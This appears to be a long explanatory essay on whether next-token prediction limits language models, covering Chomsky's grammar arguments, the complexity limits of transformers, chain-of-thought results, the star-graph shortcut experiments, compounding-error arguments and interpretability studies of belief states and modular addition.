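For example, if a three-state grammar were in the same state after two a's as after four, it would produce aabbbb. A grammar with more states fails in the same way on longer strings. Since the number of states, k, can be any number, the proof covers every finite-state grammar.

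Chomsky himself argued by counting the dependencies between symbols, which gives a sense of how quickly the number of states grows. In mirror-image strings of a's and b's, such as abba, the first half determines the second. Each of the 2ᵐ possible first halves of length m needs a different ending, so the grammar needs at least 2ᵐ states, which is over a million when m is 20.

A slightly different kind of grammar, called a phrase-structure grammar, handles the matching a's and b's easily. It builds sentences by expanding phrases. If S stands for an unfinished string, the grammar needs two rules: replace S with ab, or replace S with aSb. Applying the longer rule twice and then the shorter one gives aaabbb. *On the Limits of Finite-State Description*, a short MIT report, states that every language with a finite-state grammar also has a phrase-structure grammar, but that the reverse is false.

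English has pairs of words that work like the a's and b's. "Then" depends on "if", "or" depends on "either", and in "The man who said that it would rain is arriving today", "is" depends on "man". The clause between the two words of a pair can contain more pairs, as in "If either the man who said that it would rain is arriving today or the train is late, then we should wait". The second words of these pairs must come in the reverse order of the first words, like the second half of a mirror-image string. Chomsky concluded that English is not a finite-state language.

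This conclusion depends on both the proof and the assumption that English clauses can nest without limit. In practice, people lose track after a few levels. Chomsky anticipated this objection, saying that if sentences had a maximum length, a finite-state grammar for English would be possible, since a list of sentences is a trivial example of one, but it would be too complicated to be of much interest. His result is therefore about the rules of English rather than anyone's actual speech. Like a finite-state machine, a human brain presumably has a finite number of distinguishable states.

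### What made the proofs work

Both arguments prove that no machine fitting the description can do the task, a premise missing from "it just predicts the next token." The proofs are possible because "a single threshold unit" and "a finite-state grammar" each define a class of machines completely. Threshold units vary only in their two weights and threshold, and finite-state grammars only in their number of states and the moves between them, so each proof covers every possible value. The tasks, a table with four rows and a set of strings, are defined just as exactly. Neither proof is about logical ability or knowledge of language, so a conclusion about either requires a further claim, such as the one Chomsky made about English.

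Someone who applies such a proof to a particular system must also check that the system belongs to the class the proof covers. People who thought *Perceptrons* had discredited neural networks skipped this step.

"Predicts the next token" doesn't define a class in the same way, because it doesn't specify how the system makes its predictions. If we choose between the two rules for matching a's and b's by tossing a fair coin, the string with n a's and n b's has probability (1/2)ⁿ, and we can work out the probability of each next symbol. After aa, the next symbol is a or b with probability 1/2 each. After aab it must be b, and after aabb the string must end. A system that outputs these probabilities is a next-symbol predictor, and it generates all the matched strings and no others, which no finite-state grammar can do. So nobody could prove that next-symbol predictors in general are incapable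 of this task. Researchers have proved limits for transformers, but those proofs rely on details of the transformer design.

### The String Statistics Strawman

Chomsky also had a separate argument against the statistical models of his day, which predicted each word by counting what had followed the previous few words in a sample of text. These are now called n-gram models, where n is the length of the word sequences they count. He noted that English speakers can tell that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" is not. But presumably nobody had ever used either, or even put two of those words side by side, so a model that relies on such counts has no basis for preferring one to the other. Chomsky concluded that statistical approximation to English was irrelevant to grammar.

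This is a good objection to models that only count sequences of particular words. But a statistical model might also sort words into classes. Adjectives often come before nouns in English, and verbs often come before adverbs, so a model that tracked classes could give the grammatical sentence a higher probability even if none of its word pairs appeared in the training data.

In 2026 two American linguists published a long exchange with their critics about whether language models matter to linguistics. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their reply to 25 commentaries, describe an argument that they call the String Statistics Strawman:

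1. Language is a formal system that generates sentences from structured representations.
2. Language models, like the old Markov models, are statistical models trained on strings of words.
3. Chomsky showed in 1957 that the statistics of strings are not enough to characterise language in this sense.
4. Therefore language models do not model language in this sense.

(A Markov model is, roughly, a finite-state grammar with probabilities attached to its moves.)

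"Statistical" in the second line covers far more models than Chomsky had considered. Futrell and Mahowald compare the argument to citing the Wright brothers' early flights as evidence that jets can't cross the Atlantic. They also object to inferring that a model trained on strings can represent only strings. People learn to speak from sounds, but nobody concludes that they can represent only sounds. The coin-tossing grammar shows that a model can assign probabilities to strings and still build them from nested parts.

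A language model that processes only a limited stretch of text at a time really is a Markov model, as a sceptic can point out. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, it has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible full windows. Because this number is finite, Chomsky's theorem applies, but it implies only that the model must fail on some sufficiently long strings, as people do too. N-gram models were bad at English for a different reason. They kept a separate count for each sequence of words, so they had little data to use when a sequence was new. A transformer applies the same weights to every context, so what it learns from one sentence can affect its predictions about others.

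The argument has a precedent from the 1980s. Rumelhart and James McClelland built a network that formed the past tenses of English verbs, and Steven Pinker and Alan Prince wrote a famous critique of it. Much of the critique concerned "Wickelphones", the units in which the network encoded sounds. Futrell and Mahowald agree that Wickelphones were a strange choice, but point out that they were specific to that model and that later researchers stopped using them.

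Jeffrey Heinz and Jonathan Rawski, two of the commentators, accuse Futrell and Mahowald of caricaturing their opponents, but Johan Bolhuis and three colleagues come close to holding the caricatured position. They call language models "useless for linguistics" because the models analyse strings of words probabilistically, whereas the human mind builds hierarchical structures recursively. They add that a language model "in its current probabilistic form" can never be like the human language faculty. Futrell and Mahowald reply that a system can be both probabilistic and hierarchical, and that it might even have learned the structures that Chomsky's followers propose. *Not-So-Strange Love* (2026), McCoy's contribution to the exchange, argues that language models and theories in Chomsky's tradition are more compatible than they appear.

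### Testing models for grammar

Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether a particular model has learned grammatical structure. Checking whether it gives grammatical sentences higher probabilities than ungrammatical ones doesn't work, because probability also depends on how common the words are. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026), the article that began the exchange, reports that GPT-2 gives "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵, which makes the ungrammatical string about 64 times more probable.

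Researchers avoid this problem by changing one feature at a time, such as by comparing "are" with "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". An n-gram model would need to count sequences of at least five words to connect "keys" with the verb, and experimenters can add words in between so that even longer sequences don't include both. In one set of tests, GPT-2 assigned a higher probability to the correct verb in every case with a plural subject and in 79% of cases with a singular one. People choose the right verb in such sentences about 85% of the time.

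A plain n-gram model does fairly well on parts of BLiMP, a widely used set of paired sentences, so a good score on those parts doesn't necessarily show that a model has learned any structure. Experiments with controlled training text therefore matter more. In one, models learned agreement from sentences whose verbs always stood next to their subjects. That text was equally consistent with a cruder rule, that a verb agrees with the nearest noun, but the models still preferred "The key to the cabinets is on the table".

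Subject–verb agreement is fairly simple, and linguists have been more interested in sentences such as "Which book did she say he bought?", where "which book" is the object of a verb several words later. In 2015 Chomsky, Bolhuis and others still claimed that statistical methods could not tell "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" without built-in formal structures. Neural language models have since done well on many tests of such long-distance links, though researchers disagree about the more complex patterns. Millière and Buckner report work that traced both these links and agreement to particular circuits, the parts of a network that cause a given behaviour. But Futrell and Mahowald warn that a flexible enough method of analysis can find structure that isn't there.

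Almost all of this evidence comes from English. Bjarki Ármannsson and three colleagues tested models available in 2024 on a pattern of gender agreement in Icelandic. Native speakers accepted 99% of the correct sentences and 0.3% of the incorrect ones. The best model was right 57% of the time, and nearly all the others did worse than chance. The researchers estimate that Icelandic children master the pattern after hearing at most 20 million words. The largest collection of Icelandic text online has about 2.6 billion.

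This is a serious failure, and it undermines any claim that these models learned Icelandic as well as they learned English. But it doesn't support the String Statistics Strawman, because the English and Icelandic results come from models of the same statistical kind. A limit that followed from being statistical would apply to both languages.

### Languages that no one speaks

Another objection is that language models learn too much. In 2023 Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in the New York Times that such programs learn humanly impossible languages as easily as possible ones. An impossible language has rules of a kind that no human language uses, such as rules that depend on a word's position in the sentence rather than its grammatical role.

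Julie Kallini and colleagues, including Futrell and Mahowald, tested the claim in 2024 by training models on English and on altered versions of it. According to Futrell and Mahowald, every altered version was harder to learn than English. Jeffrey Bowers and Jeff Mitchell find this unimpressive because the hardest version had its words in random order, so there was no word order to learn. Another version scrambled the words differently for each sentence length, so learning it amounted to learning many languages at once, and several of the rest were almost as easy as English. Bowers and Mitchell cite other experiments in which models learned reversed text without difficulty.

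It isn't clear that people would do any better. Both sides cite a 2003 experiment in which adults learned real Italian rules and invented impossible ones. Futrell and Mahowald stress that participants learned both kinds about equally quickly and accurately, while Bolhuis and colleagues point to a brain network involving Broca's area, a region important for language, that responded differently to the impossible rules. These findings are compatible and suggest that people can learn an impossible rule, perhaps by treating it as a puzzle.

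The objection differs from Chomsky's proof, which showed that finite-state grammars are too weak to generate English. If language models can learn backwards English as well as ordinary English, that is a reason to doubt that they learn as children do, but it doesn't show that a model trained on ordinary English has failed to learn it.

### The poverty of the stimulus

The success of language models also does not refute Chomsky's best-known argument about children, the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. To turn "The dog is hungry" into a question, a child might move the first "is" to the front, or might move the "is" that belongs to the main clause. Both rules give "Is the dog hungry?" But for "The dog that is barking is hungry", moving the first "is" gives "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", which is wrong. Chomsky argues that what children hear is compatible with many such rules,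 yet they reliably arrive at the right ones without explicit correction and without making the mistakes that the rival rules would cause. He concludes that they must be born with constraints specific to language.

Networks trained to turn statements into questions have given mixed results. In 2018 McCoy and colleagues found that recurrent networks, an older design, learned to go by word order. Ahuja and colleagues (2025) used the same training data but changed the objective to ordinary language modelling, in which the network predicts each next token. Their models learned the rule that depends on sentence structure. In this case, the training task that sceptics cite as a limitation helped to produce the structural rule.

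That is evidence against the strong claim that nobody could learn syntax from data without innate grammatical rules. It is much weaker evidence about children, as Millière and Buckner point out, because large models learn from a different kind of input and far more of it. Children hear perhaps seven to ten million words a year. At that rate, a child would need about a million years to hear as many words as developers now use to train a single large model.

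Futrell and Mahowald accept that a form of the argument is still viable for this reason, but they see no evidence that innate grammar accounts for the difference. Researchers have built sentence structure into neural networks in various ways, and these networks learn somewhat more efficiently but still need far more text than a child does. Lidz and Howitt, in *LLMs are not children*, argue that formal linguistic theory still explains what human languages are like and how children learn them better than language models do.

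A linguist can hold that view and still accept every result about agreement in English, because the poverty of the stimulus argument is about how children come to know a grammar, while the tests measure what a model has learned by the end of training. To bring the two questions closer together, researchers now train small models on about as much text as a child might hear. They can remove particular constructions from the text and see whether a model still learns them from indirect evidence.

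## Transformers and the limits of next-token prediction

Researchers can define a transformer almost as exactly as Minsky and Papert defined a threshold unit, and they have identified tasks that a transformer cannot do in a single pass.

### A fixed number of layers

Each layer of a transformer that writes text adjusts all the tokens' vectors at the same time, using the tokens before each one. After the top layer, the last token's vector determines the probabilities for the next token. A network with 32 layers performs 32 rounds of this regardless of the input's length, although a longer input requires more work in each round.

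Engineers like the transformer because they can train it on all the tokens of a passage at once. A recurrent network processes one token at a time and updates an internal state as it goes. This makes it slower to train but gives it an extra round of computation for every token.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) shows how the fixed number of rounds limits what transformers can compute. It compares transformers with circuits of threshold gates. A threshold gate checks whether at least (or at most) some number k of its inputs are 1, so it is similar to Rosenblatt's threshold unit but simpler. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path through its gates from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve with a depth that stays the same however long the input gets and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed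 power of the input's length.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, answering in one pass, can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assume that the number of bits used to store each number inside the network grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. This is a modest assumption, whereas earlier proofs that transformers could run any algorithm relied on unlimited precision, which no real computer has.

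### Swapping five objects

*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) includes a puzzle that illustrates what transformers may be unable to do. Place A holds an apple, B a banana, C a cat, D a dog and E a hat. If the contents of A and E are swapped, then those of B and C, the places hold, in order, the hat, the cat, the banana, the dog and the apple. The puzzle becomes difficult when there are thousands of swaps.

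Five objects have only 120 possible arrangements, so a finite-state machine with 120 states can follow any number of swaps. But Chomsky showed that no finite-state machine can check whether a string is a run of a's followed by an equal number of b's. Threshold circuits of fixed depth can easily do this by counting each letter and making sure that no a comes after a b, but they probably can't follow the swaps, so neither kind of machine is simply more powerful than the other.

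Some tracking problems have a shortcut. To find out whether a light is on after many presses of a switch, you can count the presses and check whether the total is odd. The order of the presses doesn't matter. The order of swaps does, but shortcuts still exist for three or four objects. In the 1980s the mathematician David Barrington proved that with five objects the problem is as hard as any in a class called NC¹. Circuits for problems in NC¹ may get deeper in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. If threshold circuits of fixed depth could follow five objects through any number of swaps, they could solve every problem in NC¹, and the class of problems they can solve would be the same as NC¹.

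The limit on transformers rests on the assumption that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, whereas Minsky and Papert's result about exclusive-or needs no such assumption. Most specialists think the two classes are different, but nobody has proved it. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal point out in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) that nobody has unconditionally proved even that some problem solvable in polynomial time (roughly, in a practical number of steps) lies outside TC⁰.

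The swaps also appear in more familiar tasks. Merrill and colleagues found a series of twelve chess moves that exchanges two pieces on Black's back row and leaves everything else where it was, so anyone who can work out the final board from a list of moves can also follow swaps. This result assumes a notation that gives only the starting and finishing squares of each move. Standard notation also gives the piece that moved, which may make the problem easier. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) compares the swaps to phrases such as "the child of the enemy of Ann", in which each noun shifts the reference to someone else. Few people ever need to interpret such a phrase with more than three or four nouns.

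### How many swaps are too many?

The theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length. For any given length, a network with enough layers can do the task, because it can combine neighbouring swaps in parallel. With eight swaps, it can start by combining the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, leaving four rearrangements. A second round leaves two, and a third leaves one. A thousand swaps need only ten rounds.

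Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, showed how a transformer could do this for any finite-state machine. They calculated that 32 layers are enough for strings of up to 107 tokens, and 80 layers for strings of up to about 440,000, which implies about four extra layers for each doubling of length. So the theorem may hardly matter in practice for a deep model. But the figures are for a slightly idealised network with suitable weights, which training might not find.

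In small experiments, training sometimes does find them. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained transformers to follow a series of rearrangements. They then examined the networks' internal activity using probes, which are small classifiers that read information off the activity, and interventions, which replace some of the activity to see whether the answer changes. Some networks had learned to combine neighbouring rearrangements in the way just described. Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements, and then narrowed down the rest by combining. The researchers found no sign that any network went through the series one step at a time. Which method a network learned was largely a matter of luck, and the method sometimes greatly affected performance on long sequences.

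Merrill and colleagues measured how many layers a transformer needed to get over 90% of test sequences right. The number rose with sequence length, as the theory predicts, while a single-layer recurrent network was enough for every length. But the transformers also needed more layers on an easier problem that is known to be in TC⁰. Either transformers are weaker than TC⁰ or training fails to find the shortcut, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) had networks work out board positions from the moves of 10 million real games. Recurrent networks clearly beat a transformer at sizes of about 3 million and 8 million parameters, which are tiny for a language model.

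Recurrent networks matter for the sceptic's argument because they can predict the next token without being subject to this limit. A transformer is subject to it even when trained to sort emails into spam and non-spam. So the limit comes from the transformer's design, whatever the network is trained to output.

### Writing out the steps

The 2022 proof covers a transformer that answers immediately after reading its input. Merrill and Sabharwal noted at the time that it doesn't cover a transformer that also reads its own earlier output, as chatbots do when they write.

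Suppose a model writes down the arrangement after each swap. Each new line depends only on the previous line and the next swap, so producing it takes a small, fixed amount of computation. A thousand swaps take a thousand lines, and the network runs through all its layers at least once for each line. In effect, the text serves as the internal state that a transformer lacks.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, calculated how much this helps. The answer depends on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the input:

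- If it grows with the logarithm, so that an input of 1,000 tokens gets about ten steps, the model gains little, and they could find no specific reasoning problem that it would help with.
- If it grows in proportion to the input, the model can imitate any finite-state machine, including the one that follows five objects.
- If it can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

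*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) likewise found that a number of steps proportional to the input's length is enough for the five objects. According to *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), one or two layers are enough if the model writes out its steps.

These results again concern what some setting of the weights could achieve, and Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions use a slightly modified transformer. Running a large model for a million steps may also be impractical. But the results show that the limit on a single pass doesn't apply to a system that makes many passes. Such a system escapes the limit by producing one token after another and reading the result. People who call a chatbot a mere next-token predictor often mean that this process is all it can do.

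If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, the complexity results prove that a transformer of fixed depth can't track five objects through arbitrarily many swaps in a single pass. That would be evidence against understanding only if anyone who understood swapping could do it. Most people would also fail if they had to answer immediately after glancing at a list of a thousand swaps, and would want to work through it on paper.

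### A path-finding task

Written steps help a model only if it learns during training to write useful ones. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, by Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan, introduces a task that looks very easy but that networks failed to learn.

One task uses a star-shaped graph, in which several paths lead out from a centre and never meet again. Each point is labelled with a number. The network receives all the connections in random order, along with the labels of the centre and the goal, which is the far end of one of the paths. It must write out the path from the centre to the goal. Working backwards from the goal reveals the path, because only one connection leads to each point outside the centre.

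Bachmann and Nagarajan trained networks on 200,000 such stars. In standard training, a network predicts each token of the answer after seeing the correct tokens before it, even if it would have got those wrong itself. Once the networks had been shown the first point on the right path, they could therefore find the next by looking up which connection starts there, without needing to know where the goal was. Only the first step away from the centre required planning, and the networks never learned to make it. They picked a path at random, followed it perfectly, and usually ended up in the wrong place.

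To confirm this, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the networks a randomly chosen first step. On stars with ten paths or fewer, the networks then continued along that path more than 95% of the time, regardless of the goal. They call the shortcut a "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious cues.

They then changed the training in two ways. In one version, they replaced the correct earlier tokens with meaningless dummy tokens, so the network had to produce the whole path from the description of the star. In the other, they kept standard training but reversed the answer, so it ran from the goal to the centre. The table gives the share of new stars for which GPT-2 Large got the complete path right.

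| Paths | Points per path, with centre | Guessing a path | Standard training | Dummy tokens | Reversed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

With standard training, GPT-2 Large did no better than guessing. Two smaller networks, a transformer and one of a different design called Mamba, failed in the same way, so the transformer design isn't the cause. Training with dummy tokens let GPT-2 Large solve some stars but was too hard on others, and it rarely helped the smaller networks. Training on the reversed answer worked in almost every case.

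When the researchers trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first step, with no shortcut available, it still did no better than chance. Bachmann and Nagarajan's explanation is that using the goal to work out the later points on the path teaches a network the method piece by piece, and the shortcut lets it skip that work.

This is the best evidence in the debate that next-token training itself can go wrong. The networks could represent the solution and had plenty of examples, but they failed on stars generated in the same way as those they had trained on. This result challenges the view that a next-token predictor will learn anything given enough text.

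The result still falls well short of the sceptic's missing premise. A network that learns the reversed answer is also predicting the next token, so the experiment can't show that next-token predictors are unable to solve the task. A model that first wrote the path backwards as working and then copied it out forwards would get it right. Bachmann and Nagarajan say that they have no formal proof, that they didn't test very large models, and that the failure may not extend to ordinary text, though they suspect that it affects fiction. If a friend turns traitor in chapter two and chapter five reveals that he was a double agent, the author had to plan the reveal before writing chapter two. A network that has already seen chapters one to four can predict the twist without learning to plan one. This is a plausible guess, but they didn't test it.

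Later work on the swaps gives some support to their explanation. The transformers that Li and colleagues trained learned a method with many hidden stages. But the models had to give the arrangement after every step in the series, not just the last, so their training included short, easy cases as well as long ones. The two results are consistent if a network needs partial answers to learn a long computation.

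### Do small errors add up?

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has made a different argument, which applies to a model that is already trained. If a model has a probability e of going wrong at each token, the probability that it writes n tokens without a mistake is

(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 0.001 per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens has no errors about 37% of the time, and one of 5,000 tokens less than 1% of the time. On this view, a system that writes one token at a time is bound to go wrong if it writes for long enough.

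The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that errors are independent, with the same small risk at every token of every answer. Ten errors in one answer out of ten would give the same average of one per 1,000 tokens, but leave 90% of the answers faultless. Real errors probably cluster, since some questions are much harder than others. A model that has made one mistake may also be more likely to make another, because it is continuing a text unlike those it was trained on. That makes the bad answers worse, and it is the most worrying part of LeCun's argument, but the formula doesn't include it.

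The formula also assumes that no error is ever corrected. If a model corrects nine mistakes out of ten, only one token in 10,000 leaves a lasting error, and about 90% of 1,000-token answers are correct. A model can't erase a token it has written, but it can write that the last line was wrong and try again. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes written-out steps as a scratchpad that the system discards before giving its final answer, so a mistake there need not reach the reader. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* similarly suggests that a separate program could check each step and go back when one fails.

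Finally, the formula counts any departure from a single correct answer as an error. This makes sense for long multiplication, but there are many good ways to write a letter of complaint.

Bachmann and Nagarajan looked for compounding errors in their own experiment. When they gave a network the right first step and let it continue, its accuracy barely fell, even on paths of 40 points. Its failures came from the first choice, before any errors could compound. They also observe that LeCun's argument assumes training has produced a good next-token predictor. A model that makes the right next move 999 times out of 1,000 has already learned most of what the task requires.

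The argument does prove that any process with a constant risk of uncorrected error at each step will fail if it has enough steps. This applies to a monk copying a manuscript without checking it as well as to a language model. It is a good reason to test models on long tasks and measure how often they recover from errors, but it doesn't show whether a system understands.

### Klein's argument from format

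Klein rejects the redescription move as too easy and tries to supply its missing premise. His paper is unfinished. He archived it in August 2025 with a note saying that he wasn't entirely happy with that version but stood by the general argument.

He argues about the *format* of a system's representations, meaning how it structures them, whatever they are about. A set has members in no particular order. A list puts its members in a row. A tree or a network of links has more structure than a row, as when a sentence diagram groups words into phrases and phrases into clauses. Klein calls these three kinds sublinear, linear and supralinear. His argument is:

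1. People process language in supralinear formats.
2. Transformers support linear formats at best.
3. Therefore transformers do not process language as people do.

Klein bases the first premise on cognitive science, including Chomsky's case against finite-state grammars. The second premise is new. In a transformer that writes text, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the network processes "When lions eat humans" in very nearly the same way whether the text stops there or continues. Klein calls this substring invariance. He compares "To fish, you need a rod" with "To fish, you are a giant". "Fish" is a verb in the first and a noun in the second, and only the later words show which. Someone building a syntax tree for the sentence would go back and attach "fish" in the right place, but the network can't change what it did at "fish".

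It doesn't have to go back, though, because the vectors at later positions can record that "fish" turned out to be a noun, much as a listener can't change what her brain did when she heard the word, only what it does afterwards. Klein anticipates this reply and admits that his argument isn't conclusive, since a later position could in principle carry the structure of everything before it. But he sees no obvious way for transformers to do this, because each position would have to hold more as the text grew.

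The experiments on swaps suggest one way. In the networks that combined neighbouring rearrangements, the vector at each position came to hold the joint effect of two items, then four, then eight. Sentences are harder because their meaning depends on how the words are grouped, unlike the effect of a series of rearrangements. But Yao and colleagues, whose earlier work Merrill and Sabharwal mention, constructed transformers that recognise correctly nested brackets up to a fixed depth, and people can't follow unlimited nesting either. Together with the circuits that researchers have linked to agreement and long-distance dependencies, this makes the second premise look doubtful.

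Klein answers some of this by distinguishing representing a structure from having it. A photograph of a family tree contains all the information in the tree, but the operations that apply to photographs don't include following links to find a cousin. Similarly, a vector might contain information about a sentence's structure without the network handling it as a tree. The distinction is fair, but Klein also accepts that systems can build richer formats out of simpler ones, as brains presumably build maps out of neurons. By his own account, something is a tree because of the operations a system performs on it. The one-way flow of information restricts those operations, but it doesn't determine which ones a trained network has learned.

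The argument also covers only some language models. Klein deliberately discusses very simple models, takes his examples from the first version of GPT, and mostly leaves out what happens when a model reads its own output. A chatbot asked to label the parts of speech in "To fish, you are a giant" writes its labels after it has read the whole sentence.

If both premises are true, transformers are poor models of how people use language, which is the narrower claim Millière and Buckner had in mind in 2024. It wouldn't follow that transformers lack the capacity. Klein himself compares people and language models to hummingbirds and butterflies, which both evolved long tongues to reach nectar though they are barely related. He says in passing that language models can produce text without understanding it, but adds that people arguably often do so too.

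His theory is that a transformer uses shortcuts to work out which states an imaginary machine would pass through while producing the text. He expects transformers to struggle where no such shortcut exists, and the swaps with five objects are the standard example. This prediction makes his theory testable, unlike the claim that a transformer "only predicts the next token".

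## Small networks trained to predict

Proofs about transformers show what some networks cannot do in a single pass. To find out what training on prediction can produce, researchers train small networks on sequences from a source they fully understand, such as a random process, addition or a board game. They can then check whether a network has learned how the source works or only which symbols tend to follow others.

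### Runs of even length

Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin over and over. On heads it prints 0, and on tails it prints 1 twice. A stretch of its output might be 0111100110. We receive the output one symbol at a time and have to predict the next.

In this output, 1s come only in runs of even length. After an odd number of 1s, the machine is halfway through a pair, so the next symbol must be 1. After an even number, it is about to toss the coin, so the next symbol is 1 half the time. Predicting well therefore requires knowing whether the machine is in the middle of a pair. This state is hidden because a 1 looks the same whether it begins or ends a pair.

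No fixed window of recent symbols is always enough to work out the state. Suppose a predictor keeps only the last five symbols and they are 11111. If the symbol before them was 0, the run is odd so far and the next symbol must be 1. If the two symbols before them were 01, the run is even and the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A window of a thousand symbols has the same problem when they are all 1s. A predictor with a single bit of memory can track the state by flipping the bit at every 1 and resetting it at every 0.

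The machine is what Chomsky called a finite-state grammar. It has only two states, but no n-gram model can match it, however large n is. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) calls the machine the Even Process and says that no finite list of conditional probabilities can match it either.

The table gives the lowest average loss per symbol that each predictor can reach. The loss is −ln P, as for language models. Even the best predictor can't reach zero, because the coin's outcome is unpredictable.

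| What the predictor uses | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Only how common 1s are | 0.637 |
| The last symbol | 0.606 |
| The last ten symbols | 0.468 |
| The hidden state | 0.462 |

Tracking the hidden state gives the lowest loss, but predicting from only the last ten symbols comes within about 1% of it, because those symbols are all 1s only one time in 32. Training does favor tracking the state, but only slightly once the network uses a reasonably long window.

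### Why prediction might require a model of the source

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that to predict the next token well you must "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, call this sort of intuition natural but not formal. The argument behind it goes roughly like this:

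1. Training lowers a network's loss.
2. If a source will behave differently after two histories, the best predictions after those histories differ too, either at once or later on.
3. A network that treats the two histories alike will therefore sometimes predict worse than it could.
4. So a network with the lowest possible loss must distinguish all such histories, which amounts to tracking the state of the source.

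The words "or later on" in the second step explain why training on the next token can teach a network about more than the next token. Suppose a source prints two random bits and then their exclusive-or. The second bit doesn't depend on the first, so a network could forget the first bit without getting worse at predicting the second. But it would then be unable to predict the third.

A predictor that starts in the middle of a sequence usually can't determine the machine's state, so it needs a probability for each possible state. In the long run, the coin-tossing machine is halfway through a pair a third of the time. If the first symbol we receive is a 1, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the machine is halfway through a pair to 1/2. A second 1 lowers that probability to 1/3. The first 0 lowers it to zero, and from then on we always know the machine's state. Shai and colleagues call such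 a set of probabilities a belief state, though the term doesn't imply belief in the ordinary sense.

Researchers looked for belief states inside small transformers. One of their sources has three hidden states and prints the letters A, B and C. A belief state gives the probability of each hidden state, and because the three probabilities add up to 1, it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For this source, the points form a fractal. The researchers trained a transformer on the letters alone, recorded its internal activity (64 numbers at each position), and fitted the simplest kind of probe to map that activity onto the triangle. The result closely resembled the fractal predicted by the theory.

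A probe might find such a picture by accident, so they ran several checks. They fitted it on a fifth of the data and got nearly the same picture from the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the points collapsed into the middle of the triangle. The fractal appeared gradually during training, so it did not come from the network's design.

For the exclusive-or source, many belief states lead to the same next-token prediction, but the transformer still represented them differently. Distances between its internal states matched distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and differences in next-token predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). The information about belief states was spread over several layers, and much of it was gone by the last one.

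This is good evidence that next-token training can make a network represent the hidden state of a simple source. A follow-up project found the same patterns in recurrent networks. But the sources had at most five states and three symbols, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether the networks updated their belief states by anything like Bayes' rule. They also point out that the theorem behind the argument applies to recurrent networks and only suggests a hypothesis about transformers.

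The argument doesn't fully support Sutskever's word "understand". It applies to the best possible predictor, and real networks fall a little short of that. Even a small shortfall matters, because the table shows that a predictor using only the last ten symbols can do almost as well as one that knows the state. The argument also covers only the features of a source that affect its output. Predicting the coin-tossing machine, for example, doesn't require a network to represent whether the coin is a penny or a euro.

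### Adding on a clock with 113 hours

Five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock, because we subtract 12 when the total passes it. Addition modulo 113 works the same way on a clock with hours numbered from 0 to 112. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, and subtracting 113 leaves 13.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to predict the token that follows inputs such as "55 71 =". They used 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers (about 3,830) for training and kept the rest for testing.

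The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest, as a lookup table would. Its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set), then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed, sudden generalisation grokking.

By examining the weights and internal activity, Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network had learned. It turns each number into an angle and combines the angles using two identities from school trigonometry:

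cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

On a clock, for example, each hour is 30 degrees, so adding 8 and 7 means adding angles of 240 and 210 degrees. Their cosines are −0.5 and −0.866, and their sines are −0.866 and −0.5. The identities give the total a cosine of 0.433 − 0.433 = 0 and a sine of 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, so its angle is 90 degrees, which is 3 o'clock. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and the total's. Here 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.866, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

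On a single clock with 113 hours, neighbouring hours are only 3.2 degrees apart, so the right answer would score 1 and the hours next to it 0.998. The network avoids such near-ties by using five clocks, on which a step of one hour turns the hand 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as far. The right answer scores 1 on all five, while the hours next to it score differently on each. If the clocks counted equally, the right answer would score 5 in total and the hour next to it about −2.

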